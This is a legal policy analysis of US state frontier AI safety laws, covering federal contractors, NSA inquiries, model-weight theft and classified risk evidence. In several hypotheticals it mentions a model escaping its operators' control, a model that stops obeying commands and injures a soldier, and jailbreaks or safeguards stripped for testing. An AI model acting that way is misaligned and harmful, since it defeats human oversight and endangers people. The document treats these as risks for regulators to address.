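The Commerce Department could solve the staffing problem by issuing a standing authorization for state safety agencies and approved auditors. It could model this on the exemption it gave the foreign employees of approved Mythos 5 users in June 2026, according to Axios. A standing authorization would be especially useful if California made independent testing compulsory, because it would let a testing firm assign a Canadian engineer without applying for a licence each time.

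## Can states ask about AI work done for military and intelligence agencies?

Frontier developers sell their models to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as well as to the public. A state can generally apply its safety law to these developers as it does to any others, including by asking them questions. But it may not regulate the agencies, single out their suppliers or take control of federal work. Congress can also forbid such questions, as it did in 2008 after several states asked telephone companies what they had given the NSA.

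### Contractors and intergovernmental immunity

Intergovernmental immunity is the rule that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a Washington State workers' compensation law violated the ban on discrimination. The law covered only federal contract workers at Hanford, a site where the federal government had made plutonium for nuclear weapons and contractors were cleaning up the waste. It treated many illnesses among these workers as work-related unless someone proved otherwise. Because the law covered no one else, the federal government bore its costs.

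A state would repeat Washington State's mistake if it demanded safety reports only from developers with Pentagon contracts. The state frontier AI laws instead apply to developers based on computing power and revenue, so a developer has the same duties whether or not it sells to the government.

A state law can also fail by interfering too much with federal work. California banned privately run detention centres, including those that companies ran for the federal immigration authorities. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a majority of an 11-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the ban was probably invalid as applied to those centres. The federal government relied on contractors for nearly all its immigration detention in California, so the state was in effect overruling a federal decision about how to hold people. The dissenting judges considered the ban an ordinary regulation of private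 companies.

By the majority's reasoning, California could not forbid developers to sell models to the Army, or make the Army wait for a state official to approve one. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't interfere with the Army's choices in this way. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require are a little easier to challenge, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing one. If New York tried to stop a developer that hadn't filed from running a model at an Army base, the government could cite an old Supreme Court ruling that federal employees need not "desist from performance until they satisfy a state officer" that they are competent. But New York only collects the statement and does not judge competence.

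### Five states question the telephone companies

In May 2006, James Douglas Cowie and 21 other Verizon customers asked Maine's Public Utilities Commission to find out whether the company had shared their records with the NSA. Officials in four other states began similar inquiries (Walker, 2007, *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*).

| State | Who was asking | What they wanted |
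|---|---|---|
| Maine | Public Utilities Commission | Verizon's oath that its public denials were true |
| New Jersey | Attorney General | Ten companies' communications with the NSA, and the names of affected customers |
| Connecticut | Utility regulator, after a civil liberties group complained | The companies' privacy policies and their disclosures of customer records |
| Vermont | Department of Public Service | AT&T's and Verizon's conduct and policies towards the NSA |
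| Missouri | Two utility commissioners | The number of AT&T customers whose records went to the NSA, and what the records contained |

The Justice Department sued to stop all five. Maine had asked for the least, but it lost at first. In February 2007, in *United States v. Adams*, federal judge Woodcock described the dispute as "a test of wills" between the country and the state. He temporarily blocked the state's commission from enforcing its order, citing a "potential risk" to national security, according to JURIST's *Federal judge blocks Maine hearing on Verizon role in NSA surveillance* (2007).

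A week later the cases moved to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco, and in July he rejected most of the government's arguments. He found no breach of intergovernmental immunity, because the states had imposed duties on telephone companies, not on the government. He relied on *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let a state require out-of-state alcohol suppliers to file monthly reports and label the bottles they sold to military bases. He also found no discrimination, because the state laws behind the questions treated every unauthorized disclosure of customer records alike, even though the questions themselves singled out the NSA.

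The government also relied on a 1959 statute that protects information about the NSA's activities from compelled disclosure. Walker doubted that the statute would conflict with the inquiries, since the government could step in and claim a privilege over anything secret. He added that executive orders on classified information do not displace state law by themselves. He found that foreign affairs preemption did not apply because the inquiries affected foreign affairs only incidentally.

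Walker did not decide whether the inquiries were blocked by the state secrets privilege, which lets the federal government withhold evidence from a court case if disclosing it would endanger national security. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Air Force refused to hand over its report on the crash of a bomber that had been testing secret equipment. The department's head must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether the danger is real. The privilege protects particular evidence and does not invalidate a state law, though a case may fail without that evidence. The NSA's director told Walker that even confirming or denying the agency's relationship with a company would do harm, but the government conceded that some of the states' questions fell outside the privilege.

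The states had defeated the government's constitutional and preemption arguments but had not yet won the right to any answers. Vermont's regulators resumed their inquiry that October with a narrower scope.

### Congress takes the questions away

The Senate Intelligence Committee noticed Walker's ruling and thought the outcome of the litigation uncertain. It concluded that states should not regulate the relationship between communications companies and intelligence agencies. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, named after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One section, now 50 U.S.C. 1885b, concerns an "electronic communication service provider" that has allegedly assisted an intelligence agency. No state may:

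- investigate the alleged assistance
- require anyone to disclose information about it
- impose an administrative sanction on the provider for assisting
- bring or continue a case to enforce a duty to disclose it.

The act applied to pending cases, and the government returned to court with this single argument. Walker ruled against all five states in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009). The states argued that Congress had invaded their sovereignty. Walker answered that the act only prohibited state officials from investigating certain federal activities and did not force them to do anything. He also thought preemption "especially uncontroversial" where intelligence was concerned.

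The states also asked the judge to block only the questions that mentioned national security. He refused, because officials had opened every inquiry to find out about cooperation with the NSA. A state could ask the other, harmless questions in a new inquiry opened for a different purpose.

Maine lost a preliminary ruling before Congress acted, but the five states lost for good only because of the 2008 act. This is strong evidence against the idea that states are automatically barred from asking about intelligence work. If the Constitution already barred them, the government would not have needed the statute. Still, Walker was a trial judge whose rulings do not bind other courts, and another judge could be as cautious as Woodcock. *GEO Group* has also since strengthened the government's argument against any inquiry that would hamper an agency's work.

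### Does the 2008 act protect AI developers?

Congress was thinking of telephone companies, but it defined the protected providers broadly enough to include remote computing services, which store or process data for the public over a network. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers plausibly offers such a service. The act's definition of assistance also covers customer information, facilities and "another form of assistance". Read literally, that could include selling the NSA a model.

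A court might prefer a narrower reading, since the section was a response to companies that had allegedly handed over their customers' records. The 2009 ruling doesn't help much here, because the states argued mainly about sovereignty and the scope of their inquiries.

The act also protects only assistance to the intelligence community, which includes the NSA but not the armed forces as a whole. If a developer is a protected provider, California may not ask whether it gave users' chat logs to the NSA. The act would not stop California from asking whether an Army supply unit uses the same model. It probably would not block a general question about how the developer tests all its models for hacking ability either, unless the inquiry began as an attempt to learn about intelligence work.

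### Exemptions in the state laws

In SB 53, the California Legislature avoided most of these problems by not asking about federal work. It defined catastrophic risk to exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess how many people the Air Force might kill with the developer's model in a lawful war. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act use the same words. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such exclusion.

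The clauses on federal contracts follow a different pattern.

| | Excludes lawful federal activity from the risks covered | Gives way to a conflicting federal contract |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No | Yes, for the main safety duties |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, for the whole act |
| RAISE Act | Yes | No |
| Illinois act | Yes | No |

California's SB 1047 would have exempted developers from its safety duties only where those duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and the duties would still have applied to any use outside the contract. If a developer had sold the Navy the same model that ran its public chatbot, the duties would still have covered the chatbot. SB 53 omits the language about uses outside the contract, but it lifts its duties only "to the extent" of a strict conflict, which should have much the same effect.

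The New York and Illinois acts also exclude federal agencies. Under both, only a "person" can be a developer, and a person must be a business or other nongovernmental body, so an agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties. California's SB 53 does not define "person", but intergovernmental immunity would protect the agency there anyway.

### Where the exemptions fall short

The exclusion for federal activity is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but some duties do not depend on that definition. One is the duty to report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, which is a kind of critical safety incident. Suppose the Army is testing a model at a base in California when the model stops obeying commands, causing a drone to injure a soldier. Read literally, all three acts would require a developer that learned of this to report it,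 even though the Army's test was lawful. Even a short report might reveal that a classified test took place.

A model built for a secret programme raises a similar difficulty. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, and the definition does not exclude federal agencies. A developer that supplied the NSA with a new or substantially modified model would therefore have to publish a transparency report. It could redact details to protect national security, but even a heavily redacted report might reveal that the model existed.

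In California, a contract term requiring secrecy would probably release the developer from both duties. In New York and Illinois, the developer would have to redact secrets from its transparency report and rely on federal law to withhold anything classified. If the customer were an intelligence agency and the 2008 act covered the developer, that act would also override the duty to disclose the work. An exemption for models supplied only to federal agencies would be simpler. The states could limit it to the secret parts of the work so that they could still scrutinize an ordinary office chatbot for civil servants.

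### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about restrictions the company itself had placed on its models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, without Anthropic's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Officials argued that the law already governed such uses and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control. It also argued that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to piece together details of someone's life from scattered data. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then labeled the company a "supply chain risk," a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

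Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, finding that officials had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute, because it was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war.

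Neither ruling depended on state law, and SB 53 would have given Anthropic little help in resisting the Pentagon. The act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover surveillance. An autonomous weapon could kill more than 50 people, but the act excludes lawful military use. Because the exclusion covers only lawful use, someone could still claim that a strike was illegal. A California court might then have to judge a federal military operation, and the government could claim the state secrets privilege over much of the evidence.

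### When an agency wants a safeguard removed

A conflict with SB 53 is more likely over a safeguard a developer has promised in its safety framework. Suppose the framework says no customer will receive a model with strong hacking abilities unless a filter blocks requests for attack code, and the military's Cyber Command wants the model without the filter. Supplying that version would violate the framework, which SB 53 requires the developer to follow.

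The developer could argue that the promise does not bind it here, because an SB 53 framework covers catastrophic risk and lawful military hacking is not such a risk. But removing the filter creates other dangers. Criminals might steal the unfiltered model, or it might escape its operators' control, and neither is a lawful activity of the federal government.

Changing the framework would be safer. The developer could allow different safeguards for approved government customers and publish the change with its reasons, without naming Cyber Command. It could avoid having to publish a change by writing the exception into the framework from the start, as long as the framework did not then mislead the public about how the developer manages the remaining risks.

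California's contract clause can also excuse the developer. If the contract requires the developer to remove the filter, the promise and the contract strictly conflict, and the contract prevails over the act. A contract that merely allows "any lawful use" might not be enough, since the agency could use the model lawfully with the filter in place. The clause also mentions only contracts between a federal body and a frontier developer, so it might not help a developer that supplies its model through another defence contractor.

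New York and Illinois also require developers to follow their own published frameworks, but have no contract clause. A developer there that removed the filter but left its old promise on its website would need a constitutional defence. It could cite *GEO Group* and argue that the state was using penalties to decide which tools the military may have. The state would have a good answer, because the developer chose the safeguard and could have changed the promise. The state is only requiring that the published framework match what the company does.

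That answer would no longer work if a state wrote the safeguards itself. The mandatory standards that Newsom's administration proposed in November 2026 could require a filter that developers may not remove by editing a document. If applied to a model for Cyber Command, such a rule would look much more like California's ban on private detention centres. Legislators would be wise to exempt models supplied under federal contracts and keep the rule for the versions everyone else uses.

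## Do state rules on protecting model weights help national security?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the filter that blocks requests for attack code. The state frontier AI laws therefore require large developers to describe how they protect their weights and to follow through on what they describe. This helps national security a little, because it holds companies to their own promises. But the laws set no minimum security standard, and a developer usually doesn't have to tell a state that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights.

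### What a rival state gains

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before anyone can use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thinks the weights themselves might reveal the architecture.

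Stealing a model's weights would also give China the model despite its shortage of advanced chips for training, though it would still need chips to run it. The weights contain all of the model's abilities, including hacking skills that the developer's filters keep from customers. Distillation, which trains another model on its answers, captures only some of those abilities, and the developer can try to block it.

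Stealing a model's weights would give only a temporary advantage. If the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, a theft would close the gap at once, but the stolen copy would not improve and might be unremarkable a year later. A year would still give an intelligence service plenty of time to search foreign networks for flaws.

### Why developers may spend too little on security

Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, and many have the money and skill to do it. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) accept this but doubt that it is enough to protect the weights from foreign states. A company racing its competitors may see security as slowing it down, especially if they are not taking the same precautions.

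Much of the harm from a theft also falls on people other than the developer. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion, and that spending $100 million a year on better security would cut the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points. On average, the extra security would save the developer $50 million a year, half of what it costs, but would save the country as a whole $550 million. These figures are invented, but the developer's share of the loss could well be small, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a model for spying isn't trying to take the developer's customers.

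A rival state also needs only one good model. If four developers guard their weights well and a fifth doesn't, it will target the fifth. This supports a common minimum standard, which no developer can impose on its competitors.

### RAND's security levels and present defences

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and, with experts' help, scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each group. They then defined five security levels, one for each group. In general, a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it stops. Eight methods were probably beyond the three weakest groups but not beyond states, so a company needs defences against them only if it wants to keep states out.

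Level 1 is roughly the security of an average technology company. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines Level 5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about nation-state attackers than about weaker ones, so the highest levels rest on the least certain judgments.

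*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online analysis, puts leading developers at about level 3, which would leave them exposed to foreign states. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that the security standard it adopted in 2025 was meant to stop most thieves, but not state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. Thiergart and colleagues published the first version of their level 5 standard only in May 2026. Since developers keep the details of their security secret, outsiders can only estimate how good it is.

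RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. None of these incidents was a known theft of weights by a foreign state.

That is only slightly reassuring. Most advanced intruders go undetected for years, according to RAND, and many of the security experts it interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. A thief can also copy the weights without changing the originals, as SecurityWeek points out, so the developer may not notice the theft.

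### What the laws require

SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, both set a minimum standard of "reasonable" protection. The laws now in place let developers set their own standard.

| Law | Security duty | Minimum standard | When a developer must report stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Put protections in place before training | Reasonable, including against sophisticated attackers | If the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm |
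| RAISE Act as first passed (since replaced) | Adopt a protocol describing protections before deployment | Reasonable, including against sophisticated attackers | If the theft is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow its own practices | None | If death or bodily injury results |
| RAISE Act as amended | Publish and follow its own practices, described "in detail" | None | If death or bodily injury results |
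| Illinois act | Publish and follow its own practices from 2028, with a yearly audit | None | If death or bodily injury results |

SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections in place before training began. This was useful because weights exist from the first day of training, and a copy stolen near the end could be almost as good as the finished model. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill did not prescribe how to achieve adequate cybersecurity, so a court would have had to decide whether security level 3 was reasonable.

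The bill could be read either way on whether a developer had to do more than match the security of similar companies. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of similar companies, which would favour a developer that was no worse than the rest. But the protections also had to suit the risks from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Foreign intelligence services fit that definition well, so a court might have required more than the industry's usual practice.

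SB 53 requires large developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders. The more natural reading of "unreleased" includes the weights of a model such as Fable 5, which customers use online while Anthropic keeps the weights secret. The word could also be read more narrowly, to cover only models that the public cannot yet use. Smaller companies that train frontier models do not have this duty, whereas SB 1047 would have covered every developer of a model above its thresholds.

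SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that two employees will approve every transfer of weights, and an engineer then copies the weights to a laptop without those approvals. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the broken promise, even if nobody steals the laptop. Under SB 1047, the state could have asked a court to order better security, but could have sought the bill's main penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

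SB 53 is weak because it doesn't require the developer to make the promise in the first place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in November 2025 that a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The group also noted that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Under SB 53 the company must justify a material change, but no official has to accept the justification.

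The version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature first passed was a stronger answer to this complaint, because it required a protocol describing reasonable protections against "sophisticated actors". The 2026 amendments, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this requirement with California's approach.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's act will require an independent auditor to report on whether each large developer has substantially complied with the act's main duties, and to assess the developer's internal controls. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can therefore discover that a developer isn't following its two-person rule, but the act does not require the auditor to decide whether the rule would stop a foreign intelligence service.

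### A silent theft

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a large developer's model in February 2028. The model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The developer discovers the theft in May, and so far nobody has been hurt.

SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the theft to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. A theft would have counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would be hard to dispute that the risk rose once a hostile government had this model. The theft of a model with no dangerous abilities might not have counted.

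New York's original act would probably also have required companies to report a stolen model to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the act's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what companies would have to disclose.

Under the three laws as they stand, the developer would not have to file an incident report in May. If the service's hackers then used the model in September to attack several banks and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would probably still have nothing to report. Even a cyberattack this costly counts as a catastrophe under these laws only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here human hackers would be directing it.

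If the hackers attack a hospital in November and a patient dies, the theft finally becomes a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to all three states. But the developer can report it only if it finds out that the attackers used its model, which they will try to conceal. The states could learn of the theft nine months after it happened, or never.

An employee might speak up sooner because SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks and report a danger to state or federal authorities. The act's whistleblower section also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including thefts of weights that cause property loss. However, that definition only determines which employees the act protects and does not require the company to report anything.

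The developer could also report the theft to California voluntarily. But the act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, and a theft that has injured nobody is not such an incident. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to say nothing to the state until it was clear whether a voluntary report could be made public.

Federal law does not reliably fill this gap. Congress has not required frontier developers to report stolen weights. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules require listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, but they exist to inform investors and do not cover privately owned developers. Defence contractors also have cybersecurity duties, but the rules that Mitch and colleagues describe protect the government's information, not a company's commercial model.

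In practice, many developers would call the FBI, if only for help removing the intruders. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to look for security risks and report them to the federal government. Another company might wait for fear of alarming its customers and investors. If it told officials in May, they could warn hospitals and banks, and other developers could look for the same intruders.

### Can a state do anything about foreign spies?

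California cannot realistically imitate a foreign intelligence service to test a developer's defences. RAND reports that the Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, while California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year enforcing an earlier, stricter version of SB 53.

California can enforce SB 53 without running such tests, because enforcement mostly means checking whether a company did what it promised. An investigator can check the two-person rule with access records and interviews. The objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, because the state would have had to prove in court that a developer's defences were unreasonable. It could have hired expert witnesses, as parties do in negligence cases, but they might have disagreed about what a hostile government can do. If California adopts mandatory security standards, it will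 face the same difficulty.

Published security practices could also help attackers, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share. But a developer can describe a practice without explaining how to defeat it. Saying that two people approve each transfer helps thieves much less than giving the name and settings of the software that enforces the rule. All three acts let the developer redact details like these. New York's demand for detail makes it harder to inform readers without helping attackers, and a developer that redacts too much leaves readers unable to judge its security.

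The case for federal control is strongest on counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the federal government share intelligence with developers, give them more access to its penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in, and help them vet staff. States have no comparable intelligence services. Federal investigators may also want to watch intruders without alerting them, and every extra report increases the chance of a leak. SB 53 has no provision for delaying an incident report at the FBI's request.

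None of this requires excluding the states. A developer can receive a federal warning about a spy and still follow the security practices it published in California. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of governing security and expect mandatory federal standards to protect weights best, though at the highest cost to industry. To check compliance, they suggest audits and inspections, incident and risk reports, protection for whistleblowers, and penetration testing by the government. Illinois will have versions of the first three, but penetration testing is the one states are least able to provide.

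Federal agencies cannot guarantee that model weights stay secure either. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. Federal help is still worth having, but these breaches are a reason not to rely on it alone.

### What the clauses add

Most large developers would publish something about weight security even without these laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common element of the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. SB 53 adds penalties for ignoring such a policy, and it stops a large developer from having no policy or quietly abandoning one.

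This only weakly constrains a company that wants to cut costs. In the earlier example, better security cost $100 million a year, so a developer that broke its promise would save far more than the $1 million penalty for a single violation. It could also change the promise legally, because SB 53 would let it loosen its security practices if it published the change and its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticized Anthropic for a similar change, in which a new version of its safety policy weakened its commitments to pause development, although those commitments were not about protecting weights.

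The Illinois audits will probably add more, because a company is less likely to neglect a security rule that an outsider checks every year. The audits could bring a careless developer up to the standard it advertises. But if that standard is level 3, a developer can pass every audit and still lose its weights to a foreign state.

The incident-reporting clauses add almost no protection against espionage, since a successful spy has strong reason to avoid an attack that someone could trace to the stolen model. States could fix this by restoring SB 1047's approach and making a theft reportable when it demonstrably raises the risk of catastrophe. They could also require the developer to notify the FBI at the same time, keep the report confidential and let federal investigators request a delay. A state could enforce that duty without its own intelligence service, and federal agencies would learn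 of thefts that developers might otherwise conceal.

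## Can state regulators judge AI risk without classified information?

State regulators can check whether a developer keeps its security promises without access to intelligence. Judging how dangerous a model is can be harder, because some of the evidence is classified and requires a federal security clearance to see. Ball and Rozenshtein raised this objection against SB 1047. It has little force against the state frontier AI laws, which leave most of that judgment to developers. It would be much stronger if California began setting safety standards and shutting down models itself.

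### Why the evidence may be secret

To measure how much a model helps an attacker, a tester compares what the attacker could do with and without it. Suppose a group has a 1 percent chance of building a working weapon alone and a 10 percent chance with the model, which makes it ten times as likely to succeed. If the group already had a 60 percent chance, the same model might add almost nothing. State officials can measure how well a model answers questions, but they may not know what hostile groups can already do.

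State regulators may also be unable to judge a model's answers to test questions. Much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is classified, so a civilian tester can't always tell whether a model's advice on building one would work. The questions can be sensitive too, because asking about an obscure step in a weapon's design reveals that the step matters.

Software flaws raise the same problem. Suppose California had to decide whether Anthropic and OpenAI could release the models behind their undisclosed cryptographic discoveries of December 2026. Its officials would want to know how many systems were exposed and whether a foreign government had already found the same weaknesses, questions that federal officials could put to the NSA.

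The objection is weaker for chemistry and biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published research. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge AI models' risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A state could use such a public test, though it would still have to decide what score was dangerous.

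### What federal testers have

CAISI has tested far more frontier models than any state agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated the terms.

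Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a thief could do with the weights, or what a user might get after a successful jailbreak. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. When the Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Energy Department and ten of that department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons.

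The Energy Department has also found a way to make secret knowledge useful to people who aren't allowed to see it. Its National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear knowledge, then gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers were allowed to read and used to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests. Federal scientists could give a state regulator a similar list.

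The NSA's classified tests of hacking ability are harder to assess from outside. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing the document or its metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

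States lack all of this, but only partly because of secrecy. Testing an ordinary commercial model with its safeguards removed requires no security clearance. California's officials can't do it because SB 53 doesn't give them the right to, and the legislature could change that. But only the federal government can decide to share secret test questions and intelligence about adversaries.

### Which tasks need secrets?

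| Regulatory task | Where it arises | Does it need secret information? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a safety framework and reports exist | All three state frontier AI laws | No |
| Check that a developer followed its framework | All three; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Rarely |
| Decide whether an incident was reportable | All three | Rarely |
| Check that claims about risk are not misleading | All three | Sometimes, if a classified test contradicts them |
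| Judge whether a developer took reasonable care | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Sometimes |
| Set the level at which a model becomes too dangerous | California's November 2026 proposals | Often for nuclear and cyber risks |
| Order a shutdown after visible harm | California's November 2026 proposals | Rarely |
| Stop a model before it has harmed anyone | California's November 2026 proposals | Often |

SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, so an investigator mostly has to check records. If a framework promises that two outside teams will test every new model for hacking ability, the contracts and test reports will show whether those tests took place. SB 53 doesn't require the investigator to judge whether two teams are enough, which would be much harder. New York's RAISE Act works much the same way.

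The Illinois auditors will also mostly check records. They might need information from the federal government if a developer had promised to delay any model that the NSA designates as a covered frontier model. Even then, they would need to know only whether the NSA had designated the model, not which questions it had asked.

Misleading claims are harder to catch. If a developer's published tests look reassuring but a classified test found serious danger, California's Attorney General might never know to investigate. The state can still catch a company that misreports its own results, which is probably the more common problem.

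SB 1047 would have required more of the state, because a court would have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. But courts usually judge care by what a company knew or should have known, so failing to act on an intelligence report it had no access to would not normally be negligent. Secrecy would matter most if federal testers had privately warned the company. The state would want to prove the warning, and the federal government could try to keep it out of court under the state secrets privilege.

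Ball and Rozenshtein's objection applies best to the California governor's November 2026 proposals, under which the state itself would set standards and order emergency shutdowns. State officials could use public tests to set a cautious danger threshold, but they would then hold back some harmless models. If they set the threshold too high, they might let a dangerous model through. Access to classified evidence should reduce both errors but would not eliminate them.

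A shutdown is easier to justify after a visible attack. If a model is disabling hospital computers, officials don't need the NSA's assessment of it. A preventive order based on a secret federal warning would be much harder to defend, because the developer could sue and ask to see the evidence. A California order would not be shielded from ordinary judicial review the way the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 was.

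### How states receive classified information

State officials can receive some classified information. *Executive Order 13549*, signed by President Barack Obama in 2010, set common rules for sharing it with state and local governments and private companies. A federal agency must sponsor each official and show that the official has a foreseeable need for the information, so a state cannot demand a clearance for its AI regulator.

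State officials' access normally stops at Secret, the level below Top Secret, though sponsors can approve higher access case by case. State buildings may not hold anything above Secret unless a federal agency runs the site full time. The classification level of the NSA's AI tests is not public, so an ordinary state clearance may not be enough. The order also does not change the Energy Secretary's separate powers over nuclear secrets.

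A governor who signs a non-disclosure agreement can see classified information without a background check, unless federal officials find disqualifying conduct. The governor may not pass this privilege on, so the homeland security adviser who usually handles such matters needs a clearance, as does any AI specialist the adviser wants to consult. Newsom could in principle hear a classified briefing on a dangerous model and be unable to discuss it with the people who would have to draft the shutdown order.

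Information shared this way remains under federal control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called access a "mixed blessing" that some qualified people might prefer to forgo, because it stops them from sharing what they learn with colleagues who lack clearances. That would be awkward for a regulator, who has to give reasons for a decision. Still, the order preserves the power of a federal agency head to disclose secrets to someone without a clearance to meet an imminent threat to life, which could matter a great deal for AI.

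Fusion centres are the other main channel. States and large cities set them up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that police, emergency officials and federal agents could pool information about threats. There are about 80, and many have a terminal for a federal network that carries information classified up to Secret.

Fusion centres have a mixed record. In October 2012 a Senate investigations subcommittee published a review of 610 of their draft intelligence reports, written over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Officials had cancelled 188 of them, often because the drafts contained nothing useful or risked violating people's privacy. The Department of Homeland Security, which disputed the findings, could estimate only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centres. In 2020 activists published 269 gigabytes of files from a web company that served police departments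 and fusion centres, including one in northern California.

These failures give federal agencies a reason to be careful about what they share, although the Senate review is old and the leaked files were police records, not classified intelligence. The centres also specialize in crime and terrorism. They could pass on a warning that a foreign group was using a certain model, but they are not equipped to work out how much the model had helped the group.

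### Do the AI offices have access?

Developers send California their incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office also has a homeland security division. Executive Order 13549 expressly covers staff of state emergency management agencies, so a federal agency could sponsor security clearances for the people who read these reports. It is not publicly known whether any of them already have clearances.

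Illinois is in a similar position because its reports go to an emergency management agency that is also its homeland security office. New York looks worse placed because its reports will go to an office inside a financial regulator. The order covers appointed state officials in general, so the head of that office could probably qualify, but it doesn't mention financial regulators or their analysts. There is also no public sign that the new office has staff with security clearances.

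Executive Order 14409 did little to change this. It does not mention state regulators among those who may receive the NSA's assessments. It also gives them no role in its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which federal agencies run with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Federal Register text.

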